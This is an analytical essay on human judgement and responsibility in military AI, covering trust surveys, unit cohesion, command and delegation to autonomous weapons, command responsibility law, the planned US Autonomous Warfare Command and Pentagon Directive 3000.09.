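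Civilian deaths had the largest effect on trust, which fell to 0.47 for systems that killed the most civilians, the lowest figure in the survey. International regulation raised trust by about 0.1 compared with no regulation, and American regulation raised it almost as much. It made no difference whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology, which is evidence against the view that officers will trust AI simply because their opponents use it.

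Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. The survey seems to measure something broader. An officer who expects a weapon to work may still give it a low rating because it kills a thousand civilians. The descriptions also gave the precision and the death toll, which nobody knows before a war. Lushenko applies the findings to strategic advice for senior leaders, although the officers were rating technology that an army uses in the field.

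Younger soldiers appear to have similar views. According to Kahn and colleagues, a 2024 survey of US cadets by Lushenko and Robert Sparrow found that the cadets trusted AI in principle but held conservative views about its proper use and oversight. In Kahn and colleagues' own study, West Point cadets were both more excited about AI and more worried about its dangers than the civilians were. On balance, the civilians agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the cadets disagreed.

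The public is more permissive of military AI than the campaign against "killer robots" might suggest. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three were non-lethal, such as finding supply routes in satellite images. The other three were identifying targets for air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and running a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

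In every country, people on average preferred the non-lethal uses and rated the autonomous defence system lowest. Support fell as autonomy increased, and removing the person reduced it more when the system used lethal force. Even so, the average rating for the autonomous system fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. Respondents might have given a lower rating to an autonomous weapon used to attack.

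Belief that AI benefits society was the strongest predictor of support, followed by hawkish views on the use of force. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions predicted lower support for the autonomous lethal system, but was almost unrelated to support for military AI in general. People who saw more risks in AI were slightly more supportive. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may want their own country to have a technology they fear other countries having, but the survey cannot confirm this.

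The survey suggests that public opinion will do little to restrain the use of decision-support software. Respondents objected most strongly to removing the person from lethal force, and a system like Maven keeps a person involved. They weren't asked how long that person should spend on each target.

### Why shared danger matters in a unit

Trusting a comrade involves more than trusting a machine to work, because soldiers also expect a comrade to take risks for them. In their surveys of the American public for *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) distinguish trust in a system's reliability from interpersonal trust. Interpersonal trust is much closer to what military sociologists mean by cohesion between members of a unit.

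In a classic 1948 study, Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz asked why German soldiers had kept fighting when the war was clearly lost. Drawing largely on interviews with prisoners, they concluded that loyalty to the small group around a soldier mattered more than Nazi ideology. Members of such a group depend on each other for food, warning and covering fire. They also learn in combat who can be relied on, because staying at one's post under fire is stronger evidence of reliability than a promise.

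Later researchers separated social cohesion, which is how much members like each other, from task cohesion, which is their shared commitment to the job. In a 2006 review, MacCoun, Kier and Belkin argued that task cohesion is associated with better performance and that friendship adds little. The sociologist Anthony King similarly stresses training in professional armies, where soldiers who barely know each other can fight together because they have learned the same drills.

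This disagreement affects whether a robot could fit into a unit. A robot that reliably does its part might fit in quite well if cohesion depends mainly on everyone doing their part. But if cohesion depends on affection and shared danger, a robot cannot contribute to it, because it risks nothing even when it enters a building first.

### Soldiers and their robots

The best-known evidence comes from Julie Carpenter, who interviewed 23 US military bomb-disposal specialists for a study completed in 2013. The specialists used remote-controlled robots to inspect and disarm explosives, often when the alternative was to walk up to the bomb themselves. They insisted that the robots were tools, yet many gave them names, sometimes after a celebrity or a girlfriend, and some painted the name on the side. When a robot was blown up, they were angry at losing valuable equipment, but some also felt a sense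 of loss, and a few described holding funerals.

Carpenter worried that such attachment might one day make operators hesitate to send a robot into danger. The specialists said it did not affect their decisions. They may be right, although people are not always good judges of what influences them. These robots did nothing without an operator. The interviews were about the bond between a person and a machine, and while a joke funeral might bring a team closer together, the study did not measure that.

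Macdonald and Schneider (2019) surveyed American troops who direct air strikes from the ground. According to Lushenko's summary, respondents preferred crewed aircraft to drones when friendly troops were under fire. They may have wanted someone overhead who shared some of the risk. But drones have pilots too, and respondents may simply have thought that a pilot in the cockpit would see more or react faster.

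Laboratory studies of AI teammates have mostly measured performance. In 2018 McNeese and colleagues compared three-member teams that operated a simulated drone. The ten teams with software as the pilot did as well on the overall mission as ten teams with a novice human pilot, but processed targets less efficiently. Teams with an experienced human pilot did better than both. The study provides some evidence about coordination, but the participants faced no danger and shared no life outside the laboratory.

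Longer studies may come closer to conditions in a real unit. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months with an ethics adviser, either a humanoid robot or a person. Three months is long enough for habits to form, unlike the single session used in most experiments. But the study examined how the adviser shaped each cadet's moral judgement, which is a separate matter from the cadets' bonds with one another.

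None of these studies compares the cohesion of similar units with and without AI, so none can show whether AI weakens or strengthens it. Either effect is plausible. AI might weaken cohesion by making teams smaller. If one operator can do the work of a six-person drone crew, that operator has fewer comrades to depend on or to notice when they are exhausted. AI might also divide a unit into those who face the enemy and those who supervise machines from a safe distance.

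A robot that carries ammunition or checks a doorway may, however, help a team stay cohesive by keeping its members alive, since constantly replacing casualties makes it hard for any group to hold together. Learning to operate a complicated machine together could also bring operators closer. These effects could easily differ between a bomb-disposal team working around one robot and an infantry platoon taking orders from a headquarters that relies heavily on software.

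A platoon depends heavily on trust between soldiers and their leaders, which sociologists count as part of cohesion. Soldiers accept dangerous orders more readily if they believe the officer has thought about the risk to them. They might doubt this if they learned that the officer had simply accepted a program's recommended route, even if it was safer than the one the officer would have chosen.

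## Command, delegation and responsibility

An officer who accepts a recommended route is still responsible for the soldiers who take it, whether the recommendation came from a program or a person. Commanders constantly delegate tasks because nobody can run a battle alone, but they remain accountable for the results.

Australian doctrine, as quoted in *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), divides command into five elements: responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership. Control is narrower than command and mostly concerns how other units carry out their orders.

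Suppose a captain orders a lieutenant to hold a bridge until six in the evening and explains that a retreating battalion needs it to cross the river. The platoon must not fire towards the village on the far bank, and it must report if the enemy brings up tanks. The captain picked this lieutenant after watching them do two similar jobs well, and checks on them by radio. If the platoon shoots villagers, the lieutenant is responsible for the shooting, while the captain is responsible for the choice of lieutenant, the orders and the supervision.

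### Giving the same task to a machine

Now suppose the captain sends a group of armed robots to hold the bridge.

Stating the purpose is now easier because language models can turn a spoken order into a plan, but the limits the captain leaves unsaid remain a difficulty. The lieutenant knows that holding the bridge does not justify firing into a column of refugees. The robots' software may have learned this too, but the captain has less reason to rely on it.

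A commander's limits transfer well to robots. A robot can keep its fire away from a village more precisely than a tired platoon can, provided its position data are accurate.

Judging a robot's competence differs from judging a lieutenant's. A lieutenant who has handled two bridges sensibly will probably handle a third, whereas a robot might succeed a thousand times and then fail because snow has covered the road. But testers can put the software through thousands of simulated attacks, more than any lieutenant could undergo, and the results apply to every robot that runs the same version.

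A lieutenant might question an order, perhaps by pointing out that a bridge is too weak for the battalion's vehicles. A simple munition cannot do this, but a robot with a language model can point out such a problem when it detects one, although a captain who finds the questions annoying may turn them off.

At four o'clock the lieutenant sees the battalion crossing at a ford upstream. The order was to hold the bridge until six, but the battalion no longer needs it, so the lieutenant calls the captain or withdraws. The robots would stay and keep shooting unless someone had given them a view of the ford and told them to check whether the battalion still needed the bridge. This is a serious problem for any weapon that is out of contact when a ceasefire begins.

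Soldiers must also refuse orders that are clearly criminal. Engineers can program a machine to refuse some orders, and neither fear of punishment nor loyalty to its unit would stop it from refusing. But a few people could remove the rule from every machine in one update, whereas a government that wants thousands of soldiers to fire on a crowd has to get each of them to obey. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany (2025) opposes autonomous weapons, even if they follow the rules of war better than people do, because the human capacity to act is important. A soldier can, for instance, spare an enemy whom it would be lawful to kill.

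The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller objects to saying that a weapon "decides" anything, because this treats the weapon like a person. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a commentary on Heller's work, replies that the machine still takes over a role that people understood to rest on human judgement. Both points seem right. The captain at the bridge has used a weapon rather than instructed a subordinate, but no person is now making the judgements that the lieutenant would have made.

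### From "control" to "command"

Hepworth and colleagues want to replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". The commander would give a machine the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and the machine would work out the rest and could pass parts of the task to other machines. Devitt introduced "meaningful human command" in 2023 for instructions fixed in advance, modelled on the directives that patients leave for their doctors.

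One argument against close supervision is that it needs a radio link, which an enemy can disrupt, and takes time, which cancels much of the benefit of automation. Another is that armies already assign responsibility through command. Deveraux (2026) argues similarly in a monograph for the US Army War College, urging the Pentagon to define human judgement across the whole engagement process and to stop fixating on what an operator can do after activating a weapon.

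Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a fictional scenario. A soldier needs surgery at once, but enemy air defences keep rescue aircraft away, so the commander sends the soldier to hospital in a driverless vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes. The commander picks one that runs partly under trees and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If changing route would add more than 5% to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do.

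The vehicle first slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2–3%. Then it meets a fallen tree, and a detour would add 7%. Its message to the commander does not get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it.

The story is a poor guide to weapons. On a one-hour journey, a 7% delay exceeds the 5% limit by just over a minute, and a sensible human driver would have done the same. But a munition might cross the edge of its search area because there is a radar just outside, and the officer may have drawn the edge there to keep the munition away from a clinic. Losing contact gives the machine in the story more freedom, but it should usually give a weapon less, since nobody can correct a mistake.

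The order is also ambiguous. It required the vehicle to report a long delay, but the paper treats 5% as the point where the vehicle's authority ends. In a trial over a mistaken attack, lawyers could argue at length about that difference.

The paper also rates machines against six principles of mission command. In 2020 Robert Bunker judged that machines could accept risk but could not take part in mutual trust. He answered "yes and no" for shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change these four answers to "yes", with qualifications for understanding and initiative. They rely heavily on the story, in which they chose to have the vehicle perform well. They also acknowledge that nobody has defined or measured a machine's understanding in such a team.

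"Command" is a better description than "control" of how officers work. A general doesn't supervise every shot, yet nobody thinks the general has lost command. As a standard for weapons, though, command is weaker than any standard that requires a person to be able to intervene, such as ICRAC's. It still requires training, testing and accountability, much as Horowitz and Scharre's standard does, but it doesn't guarantee that a person can stop an attack. The proposal would be much safer if it separated limits that a machine may relax, such as journey time, from limits that it may never relax, such as where and what it may attack.

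### A mistaken engagement in Afghanistan

Human command can also go badly wrong even when everyone does their job. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes an incident in August 2009, when Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khost. Three platoons had landed on a high ridge in the dark. Twenty hours into a 27-hour firefight, the Rangers had taken casualties and climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet, and smoke from burning ammunition was drifting up the ridge.

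Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was following the patrol and closing in. Snipers with powerful scopes reported enemy movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one with a bullet and the other with a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos immediately told the commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

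Suppose a machine had received the same cues. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the chance that the people on the ridge were enemies was 50% before any reports came in, and each of the three reports was four times as likely if they were enemies as if they were not. If the reports were independent, the odds would be 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, a probability of about 98%. Software that combined the reports this way would have recommended firing, and an autonomous weapon with a 95% threshold would have fired.

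But the reports may not have been independent. The snipers and the machine gunners could have been looking at the same movement, and both may have expected to see enemies because of the intercepts. The intercepts showed that enemies were nearby but didn't identify who was at that spot. If the three reports amounted to only one piece of evidence, the odds that the people there were enemies were 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A one in five chance of shooting friends is far too high when there is time to check. Software could allow for this overlap only if its designers had thought of it.

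Another kind of data, the Rangers' locations, might have prevented the mistake. If every Ranger had carried a working locator, a machine could have shown friendly troops at the target and blocked the shot. That safeguard would have failed if a locator had failed, as the Tornado's identification equipment did in 2003. Ramos accepts that software might have changed the outcome by combining sensor data and flagging contradictions, but rejects letting the machine decide.

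The engagement is weak evidence for that conclusion, because experienced people with good equipment made the wrong decision and nobody in the account objected. Ramos's better argument is that battlefields differ. Autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. In a city street, a child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and a soldier has to infer which from behaviour and context. Computers may get better at this, but success over the ocean would be poor evidence that they had.

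The case is good evidence that responsibility is easier to trace when a person decides to fire. The wounded Rangers' commander knew within minutes who had made the decision and could ask what that person had seen and why they believed it. If a machine had fired, the commander would have had a log and several people who had each contributed to the outcome.

### What judgement needs as automation grows

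Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thinks a human must remain the "final decider", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*. But the person who makes the final decision may have very little to base it on.

An article on algorithmic targeting in The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, describes a scenario in which an Australian commander receives a recommendation at 2:47 am to strike one of seven targets on a list. An ally supplied the software, and the ally's intelligence staff, whom the commander has never met, spent 16 hours studying the target's habits. The software gives a confidence of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, including 30 for the legal officer. The commander asks whether the ally's standard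 or Australia's applies, puts a question to the ally's staff, and approves the strike. The strike goes well, but the article calls the commander lucky, because no procedure existed and the commander had to invent one.

The scenario is useful for checking what judgement requires:

- **Knowledge of tested limits.** The commander needs to know where the software has worked and where it has failed. A score of 0.94 means little without this.
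- **Time to deliberate.** Ninety seconds may be enough to confirm a target that staff studied for a week. It is too short to discover that the ally's staff misunderstood something.
- **Independent information.** The recommendation, the target's history and the answer to the commander's question all come from the ally. A drone feed that the Australians control would be worth more than another ally's signature.
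- **Authority to stop.** The article reminds its readers that they "can say no". They can do so in practice only if their superiors don't punish them when a target they rejected turns out to have been real.
- **Practised skill.** Someone who has rejected a bad recommendation in training, with the clock running, is more likely to do it at 2:47 in the morning.

The article drafts five procedures that units could try. Before approval, the operator would read out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's name and the origin of its data, and the commander would acknowledge each. Staff would flag targets if the training data was doubtful or came from an ally. Riskier strikes would need a second approver. The legal officer would ask five set questions, starting with whether the target looks lawful on evidence independent of the AI. After the strike, the unit would record the model, the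 score and the checks for later review.

The independent-evidence question is probably the best of these, because it can expose a case that rests entirely on the software. But asking five questions in 30 seconds leaves six seconds for each question and its answer. Skitka's two-person crews caught no more errors than people working alone, so the second approver helps only if they know something the first does not. A commander who needs these checks but doesn't have time for them should treat that as a reason not to strike, unless waiting would put people in serious danger.

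Practised skill deserves more attention than it usually gets, because software can erode it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation takes over the routine work through which people keep their skills, and leaves them the rare emergencies that need those skills most. In 2014 Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation turned off. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising a failed instrument.

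Medicine offers a closer parallel to checking a target. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before its introduction. The study was observational, so differences between the patients could explain part of the drop. If reliance on the AI explains it, a few months of use was enough to weaken a skill these doctors used every day.

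Relying on AI could gradually weaken officers' judgement. Officers learn judgement by making many small decisions as lieutenants and captains and seeing the results. If software makes most of those decisions, colonels in 2045 may have approved thousands of recommendations but made few plans of their own. The Cove recommends courses on AI targeting for new officers and at staff colleges, which would teach the rules but give little practice. Units would also need exercises in which they plan without the software, or in which officers write down their own decision before seeing the software's recommendation. These exercises would take up training time that the software was supposed to save.

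### Command responsibility in law

A commander can be guilty of a crime that someone else committed. Article 86 of Additional Protocol I sets out this rule, and Article 87 requires commanders to prevent, stop and report violations. Article 28 of the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court has a similar rule for military commanders. Prosecutors have to prove three things about the commander, apart from the crime itself.

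Command responsibility for a subordinate's crime has three elements. The first is effective control, which international judges have defined as the material ability to prevent or punish the crime. A rank or title isn't enough. The second is knowledge. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the commander must have known of the crime or had information that should have led them to conclude that it was happening or about to happen. The Rome Statute also covers a commander who "should have known" in the circumstances. The third is the commander's failure to take the measures within their power to prevent the crime or have the offenders punished.

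Command responsibility assumes a subordinate who can commit a crime. If a lieutenant's soldiers shoot prisoners and the captain ignores the reports, the captain may be guilty. If a robot shoots people who are surrendering, it has committed no crime, because it has no criminal intent and no court could try it. Command responsibility therefore doesn't cover the robot's own act, but it still applies if a human operator used the robot criminally and the captain let it happen.

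The captain can also be directly responsible, like anyone who uses a weapon. A captain who sends robots to the bridge knowing that they will fire on people with their hands up has ordered an unlawful attack. The case is harder if the captain honestly didn't expect them to do so. Most war crimes require intent or knowledge, and although some judges have accepted recklessness, an honest mistake is generally not a war crime. That was true long before AI. The officers who approved the strike on the school in Minab might escape conviction for the same reason, even though people were involved in every step.

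The three elements are still a useful guide to what a commander of machines should do. Knowledge depends on records. If units report each failure, the next captain can hardly claim ignorance, which is a strong argument for the after-strike reviews that The Cove proposes. Effective control becomes the ability to restrict the robots, recall them or take them out of service, though a captain who can do all of this may still be unable to fix the software. Punishment has no real equivalent, because withdrawing a faulty robot may prevent further deaths but doesn't hold anyone to account for a death it has already caused.

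A state is still responsible for violations by its armed forces, whatever weapon they used, and may owe compensation. Military courts can also punish negligence or neglect of duty, although states rarely use them against their own officers over mistakes in targeting.

### The responsibility gap

Philosophers have argued that the problem extends beyond criminal law. Andreas Matthias, who named it in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and can control it. Some machines learn while in use, so their behaviour comes to depend on experiences that neither the manufacturer nor the operator chose or can predict. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody can fairly be blamed for some of what they do.

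Robert Sparrow applied the idea to war in *Killer Robots* (2007) by imagining an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. The programmers might be to blame if they had been careless, but not if they had warned users that the machine might make choices they could not foresee. Blaming the commander seems unfair if the machine chose its own targets, and blaming the machine is pointless because nobody can punish it. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for others to control fully but too immature to be fully responsible. He holds that using these weapons is wrong because a just war requires someone to be answerable for each death.

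Hepworth and colleagues reply that people always make the decisions that lead to a weapon's use, so there is always a chain of responsibility. This is true, but it doesn't fully answer Sparrow. If ten people in the chain each acted reasonably, perhaps none of them deserves blame for a resulting death. The paper also assigns accountability to the military unit, while criminal courts convict individuals.

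A better reply is that a commander who launches a weapon they cannot predict is responsible for taking that risk. Someone who lets a dangerous dog loose in a playground is not excused because the dog chose whom to bite. This reply works well for reckless launches, and it fits Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, which requires that someone understood the system and their own responsibility beforehand. But it leaves no one to blame when the commander took every reasonable precaution and the weapon failed in a way nobody had seen before.

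Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in 2016 that some deaths of that kind may be nobody's fault. If governments set a demanding standard of reliability and everyone meets it, the remaining accidents resemble the collapse of a well-built bridge in a freak storm. This seems right for rare failures, and Sparrow's demand that someone answer for every death would rule out many ordinary weapons too. But the argument depends on a strict, public standard, and so far the armed forces that use these systems publish very little about their errors.

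Some people think the debate puts too much weight on blame. CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US military, advised states to focus on reducing mistaken attacks instead of on the process of human control. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, argues in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* that experienced operators and suitable controls would let autonomous weapons make the use of force more ethical. If a weapon killed half as many civilians, refusing it because no one could be blamed for its errors would be hard to defend to the civilians who would die as a result. But officers who expect blame check more carefully, and without such checks it would be difficult to know that the weapon was killing fewer people.

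In practice, the gap probably comes more from missing evidence and divided duties than from machines that learn. The radar munition described earlier does not learn in flight, but its officer can still avoid blame if the testers kept poor records or nobody assigned the job of checking for clinics. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) argues that the law on responsibility has not kept pace with weapons already in the field. US Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep authority over lethal force with humans, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. Such a law would do more if it required a force to name the responsible person before each launch and give that person the power to refuse.

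### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

Naming that person may soon become more complicated in the United States. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. According to Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*, it would be the military's 12th combatant command. A combatant command controls forces from several services, either in one region or for one function.

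*U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a four-star officer will lead the command and that it will have "service-like authorities", meaning it could do some of the work of an army or navy, such as buying equipment. Hegseth wants to bring buying and fighting closer together, so that front-line units and engineers can adapt drones quickly. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that the services are also creating career fields for autonomy specialists and that each will set up its own component of the command.

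In early December the command did not yet exist. A team called Project Agincourt is preparing it under Owen West, a former Marine and Goldman Sachs energy trader, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL. Their November 30 memo says the command's mission has official approval. According to Vincent, the memo sets deadlines of January 7, 2027, for sending President Trump a nominee for commander and October 1, 2027, for a first working version of the command.

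The command still needs a law and money. The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill would allow but not require the Pentagon to create it, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the committee debated at length whether this was the right structure. If Congress does not act, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has, according to the memo. The Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for 2027 for the group it reportedly planned to turn into the command, more than it requested for the whole Marine Corps, according to The Cipher Brief's *Pentagon’s Bet on Autonomous Warfare*. Myers (2026) reports in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* that the start-up money depends on a budget bill that may not pass.

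Nothing announced so far settles who would command autonomous weapons in battle. The approved mission is mainly to build and sustain unmanned forces, though it also includes delivering "persistent combat power". Senate staff described a similar role in June. In DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026), one staff member explains that an earlier drone programme bought equipment without a coherent way to organise it into forces and deliver them to the commanders who would use them. The staff expected the services to eventually take back the job of preparing these forces. Common Dreams reports that Senator Roger Wicker, the committee's chairman, also wants the command to standardise how all the services use unmanned systems in combat.

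The closest existing model is probably US Special Operations Command, which trains and equips its own forces but usually hands them to a regional commander for a mission. If the new command works the same way, an admiral in the Pacific would still decide whether to launch a drone swarm there. Regional commanders may also want their own specialists. Southern Command, which covers most of Latin America, is already setting up an autonomous warfare command, according to Joint Base San Antonio.

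This arrangement could improve human control, because one organisation could test every system properly and teach all the services the same facts about its limits. It could also separate the people who know a system's flaws from the person responsible for using it. The new command's engineers would know that a drone confuses ambulances with army trucks in heavy rain, while the admiral would decide whether to launch it in the monsoon. The admiral can answer for that decision only if the warning reaches the admiral's staff before the launch and someone there has the authority to ground the drones in heavy rain.

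## What armed forces' policies say about judgement, professionalism, cohesion and deterrence

US policy partly addresses the problem of drones in the monsoon. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rules on autonomy in weapons, requires each service to make sure that operators and commanders understand a system's limits in realistic conditions. It also requires regional commanders to use the system in a way that fits its testing and approval. An admiral who launched the drones in weather they hadn't been tested in would be breaking those rules, perhaps unknowingly.

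Military policies on AI contain both orders and declarations. An order gives somebody a task, such as testing a weapon or signing an approval, and an inspector can check whether they did it. A declaration states a value or an intention. Officials tend to write both with the word "will", which makes them easy to confuse.

### Directive 3000.09

Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the directive in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is 24 pages, up from 15, and adds ethical principles, a flow chart and a working group to help officials through the process. Experts told Breaking Defense that the revision imposed no major new limits.

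Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on how narrowly a person has chosen the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only an individual target or a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not all tanks of a given model. A missile fired at a chosen column is semi-autonomous even if its software chooses which tank to hit, but the jammed munition that searches for any radar on its list is autonomous.

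Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous also depends on how its crew uses it. A homing missile that locks on after launch qualifies if the crew's procedures maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the selected target. If the crew fired the same missile carelessly into a crowded strait, it would in effect select its own target.

The directive's central rule requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever commanders and operators use force, but it doesn't ensure that anyone exercises that judgement. The glossary does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service explains that the rule does not require manual control of the weapon, but does require broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use it. A weapon with nobody in or on the loop can comply, so Admiral Cooper's assurance that humans will always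 make the final decision to shoot goes further than the directive.

The more specific rules are easier to enforce. Testers must show that a weapon works against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or get an operator's input. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls and have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The services must certify that operators have learned to exercise judgement. Anyone who authorises or operates a weapon must do so with "appropriate care" and within the law of war.

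The Pentagon's directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", and adds that this does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never firing. That is reasonable, but the directive sets no figure for an acceptable level. It makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds.

### Reviews, exemptions and waivers

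Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before entering service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. They must verify, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environment or targets change substantially.

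Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review, although they still need ordinary testing and legal review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles from sudden or mass attacks by engaging equipment, not people
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, also by engaging equipment
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jammers

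The exemption for defending bases is understandable, since there is little time to react and the target is usually a missile. But a target that counts as equipment can have people in it, as the Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003 did. A new system like the Patriot would probably be exempt today if an operator supervised it.

The directive's exclusions include cyber capabilities, mines and any system that is not a weapon system. The last exclusion probably covers Maven, the software behind most of the American strikes on Iran, so the rules on human judgement in weapons do not clearly apply to it. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* adds that the directive binds only the Defense Department, and not police, border forces or the CIA, which has flown armed drones abroad.

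The deputy defense secretary can also waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The duties to test the weapon and design it for human judgement remain, but the senior reviewers no longer check that they have been met. Congress now requires the Pentagon to report any waiver, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. It also requires a yearly report, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

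DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials stressed they meant to act in a trustworthy manner but repeatedly declined to say publicly which weapons had gone through review.

### The Pentagon's 2026 strategy and the overdue revision

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth sent senior Pentagon leaders a memorandum on AI strategy headed "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance" (Department of War, 2026). It mostly orders faster adoption, and it tells leaders to accept that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than imperfectly aligned AI. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* describes a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI.

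Directive 3000.09 is non-statutory, but the Pentagon may never have meant the board to waive its rules, and the directive has its own waiver procedure. If the board can nevertheless waive a testing rule for a targeting program, Congress might not be told, because the duty to report covers only waivers made under the directive.

The strategy gives orders about speed but only makes declarations about dominance. It requires officials to measure how quickly they adopt AI. GovCIO Media quotes Emil Michael, the research under secretary, as saying that "speed defines victory in the AI era". Michael also holds one of the three posts that must approve an autonomous weapon before development. An official can favour speed and still reject a bad weapon, but the two duties are awkward to combine.

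On June 5, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) calls for faster adoption and promises that systems will be robust, steerable and controllable. According to Small Wars Journal, the update must ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. The journal's summary also says that commanders at every level are personally accountable for preventing AI from censoring speech, embedding ideological bias or enabling unauthorised surveillance. That passage does not mention mistaken strikes.

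The short deadline worried Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona. He wrote to Hegseth about the danger to American and allied forces if the Pentagon compressed testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) first reported the letter. Gallego asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire. According to his office, he also asked whether enemies might deliberately cause an accident with an autonomous weapon so that allies would stop letting American forces use their bases and airspace.

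The 90 days ended on September 3, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also gave early September as the deadline. The Pentagon appears to have published no revised version by early December, so outsiders can still judge only the 2023 text. The defence committees in Congress may learn of a change first, since the law requires the Pentagon to notify them within 30 days.

Experts disagree about how much the directive needs to change. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the Pentagon's own university, calls it necessary but insufficient in scope and depth. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover targeting software. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers updating the directive to rewriting it. The gap around Maven seems the most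 urgent to fix, whichever method the Pentagon chooses.

Congress could also write part of the standard into law, which a defense secretary could not waive. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports one attempt to do this, and Senator Kelly's provision, which O'Shaughnessy and Oyer describe, has the same aim.

### Britain's rules and its new plans

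The British defence ministry published *Ambitious, safe, responsible* in June 2022. It commits the ministry to "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement", as The Cove quotes it. This involvement can mean either supervising the system live or setting its limits in advance. An officer who launches the jammed radar munition with a time limit and a search area could therefore comply with the policy.

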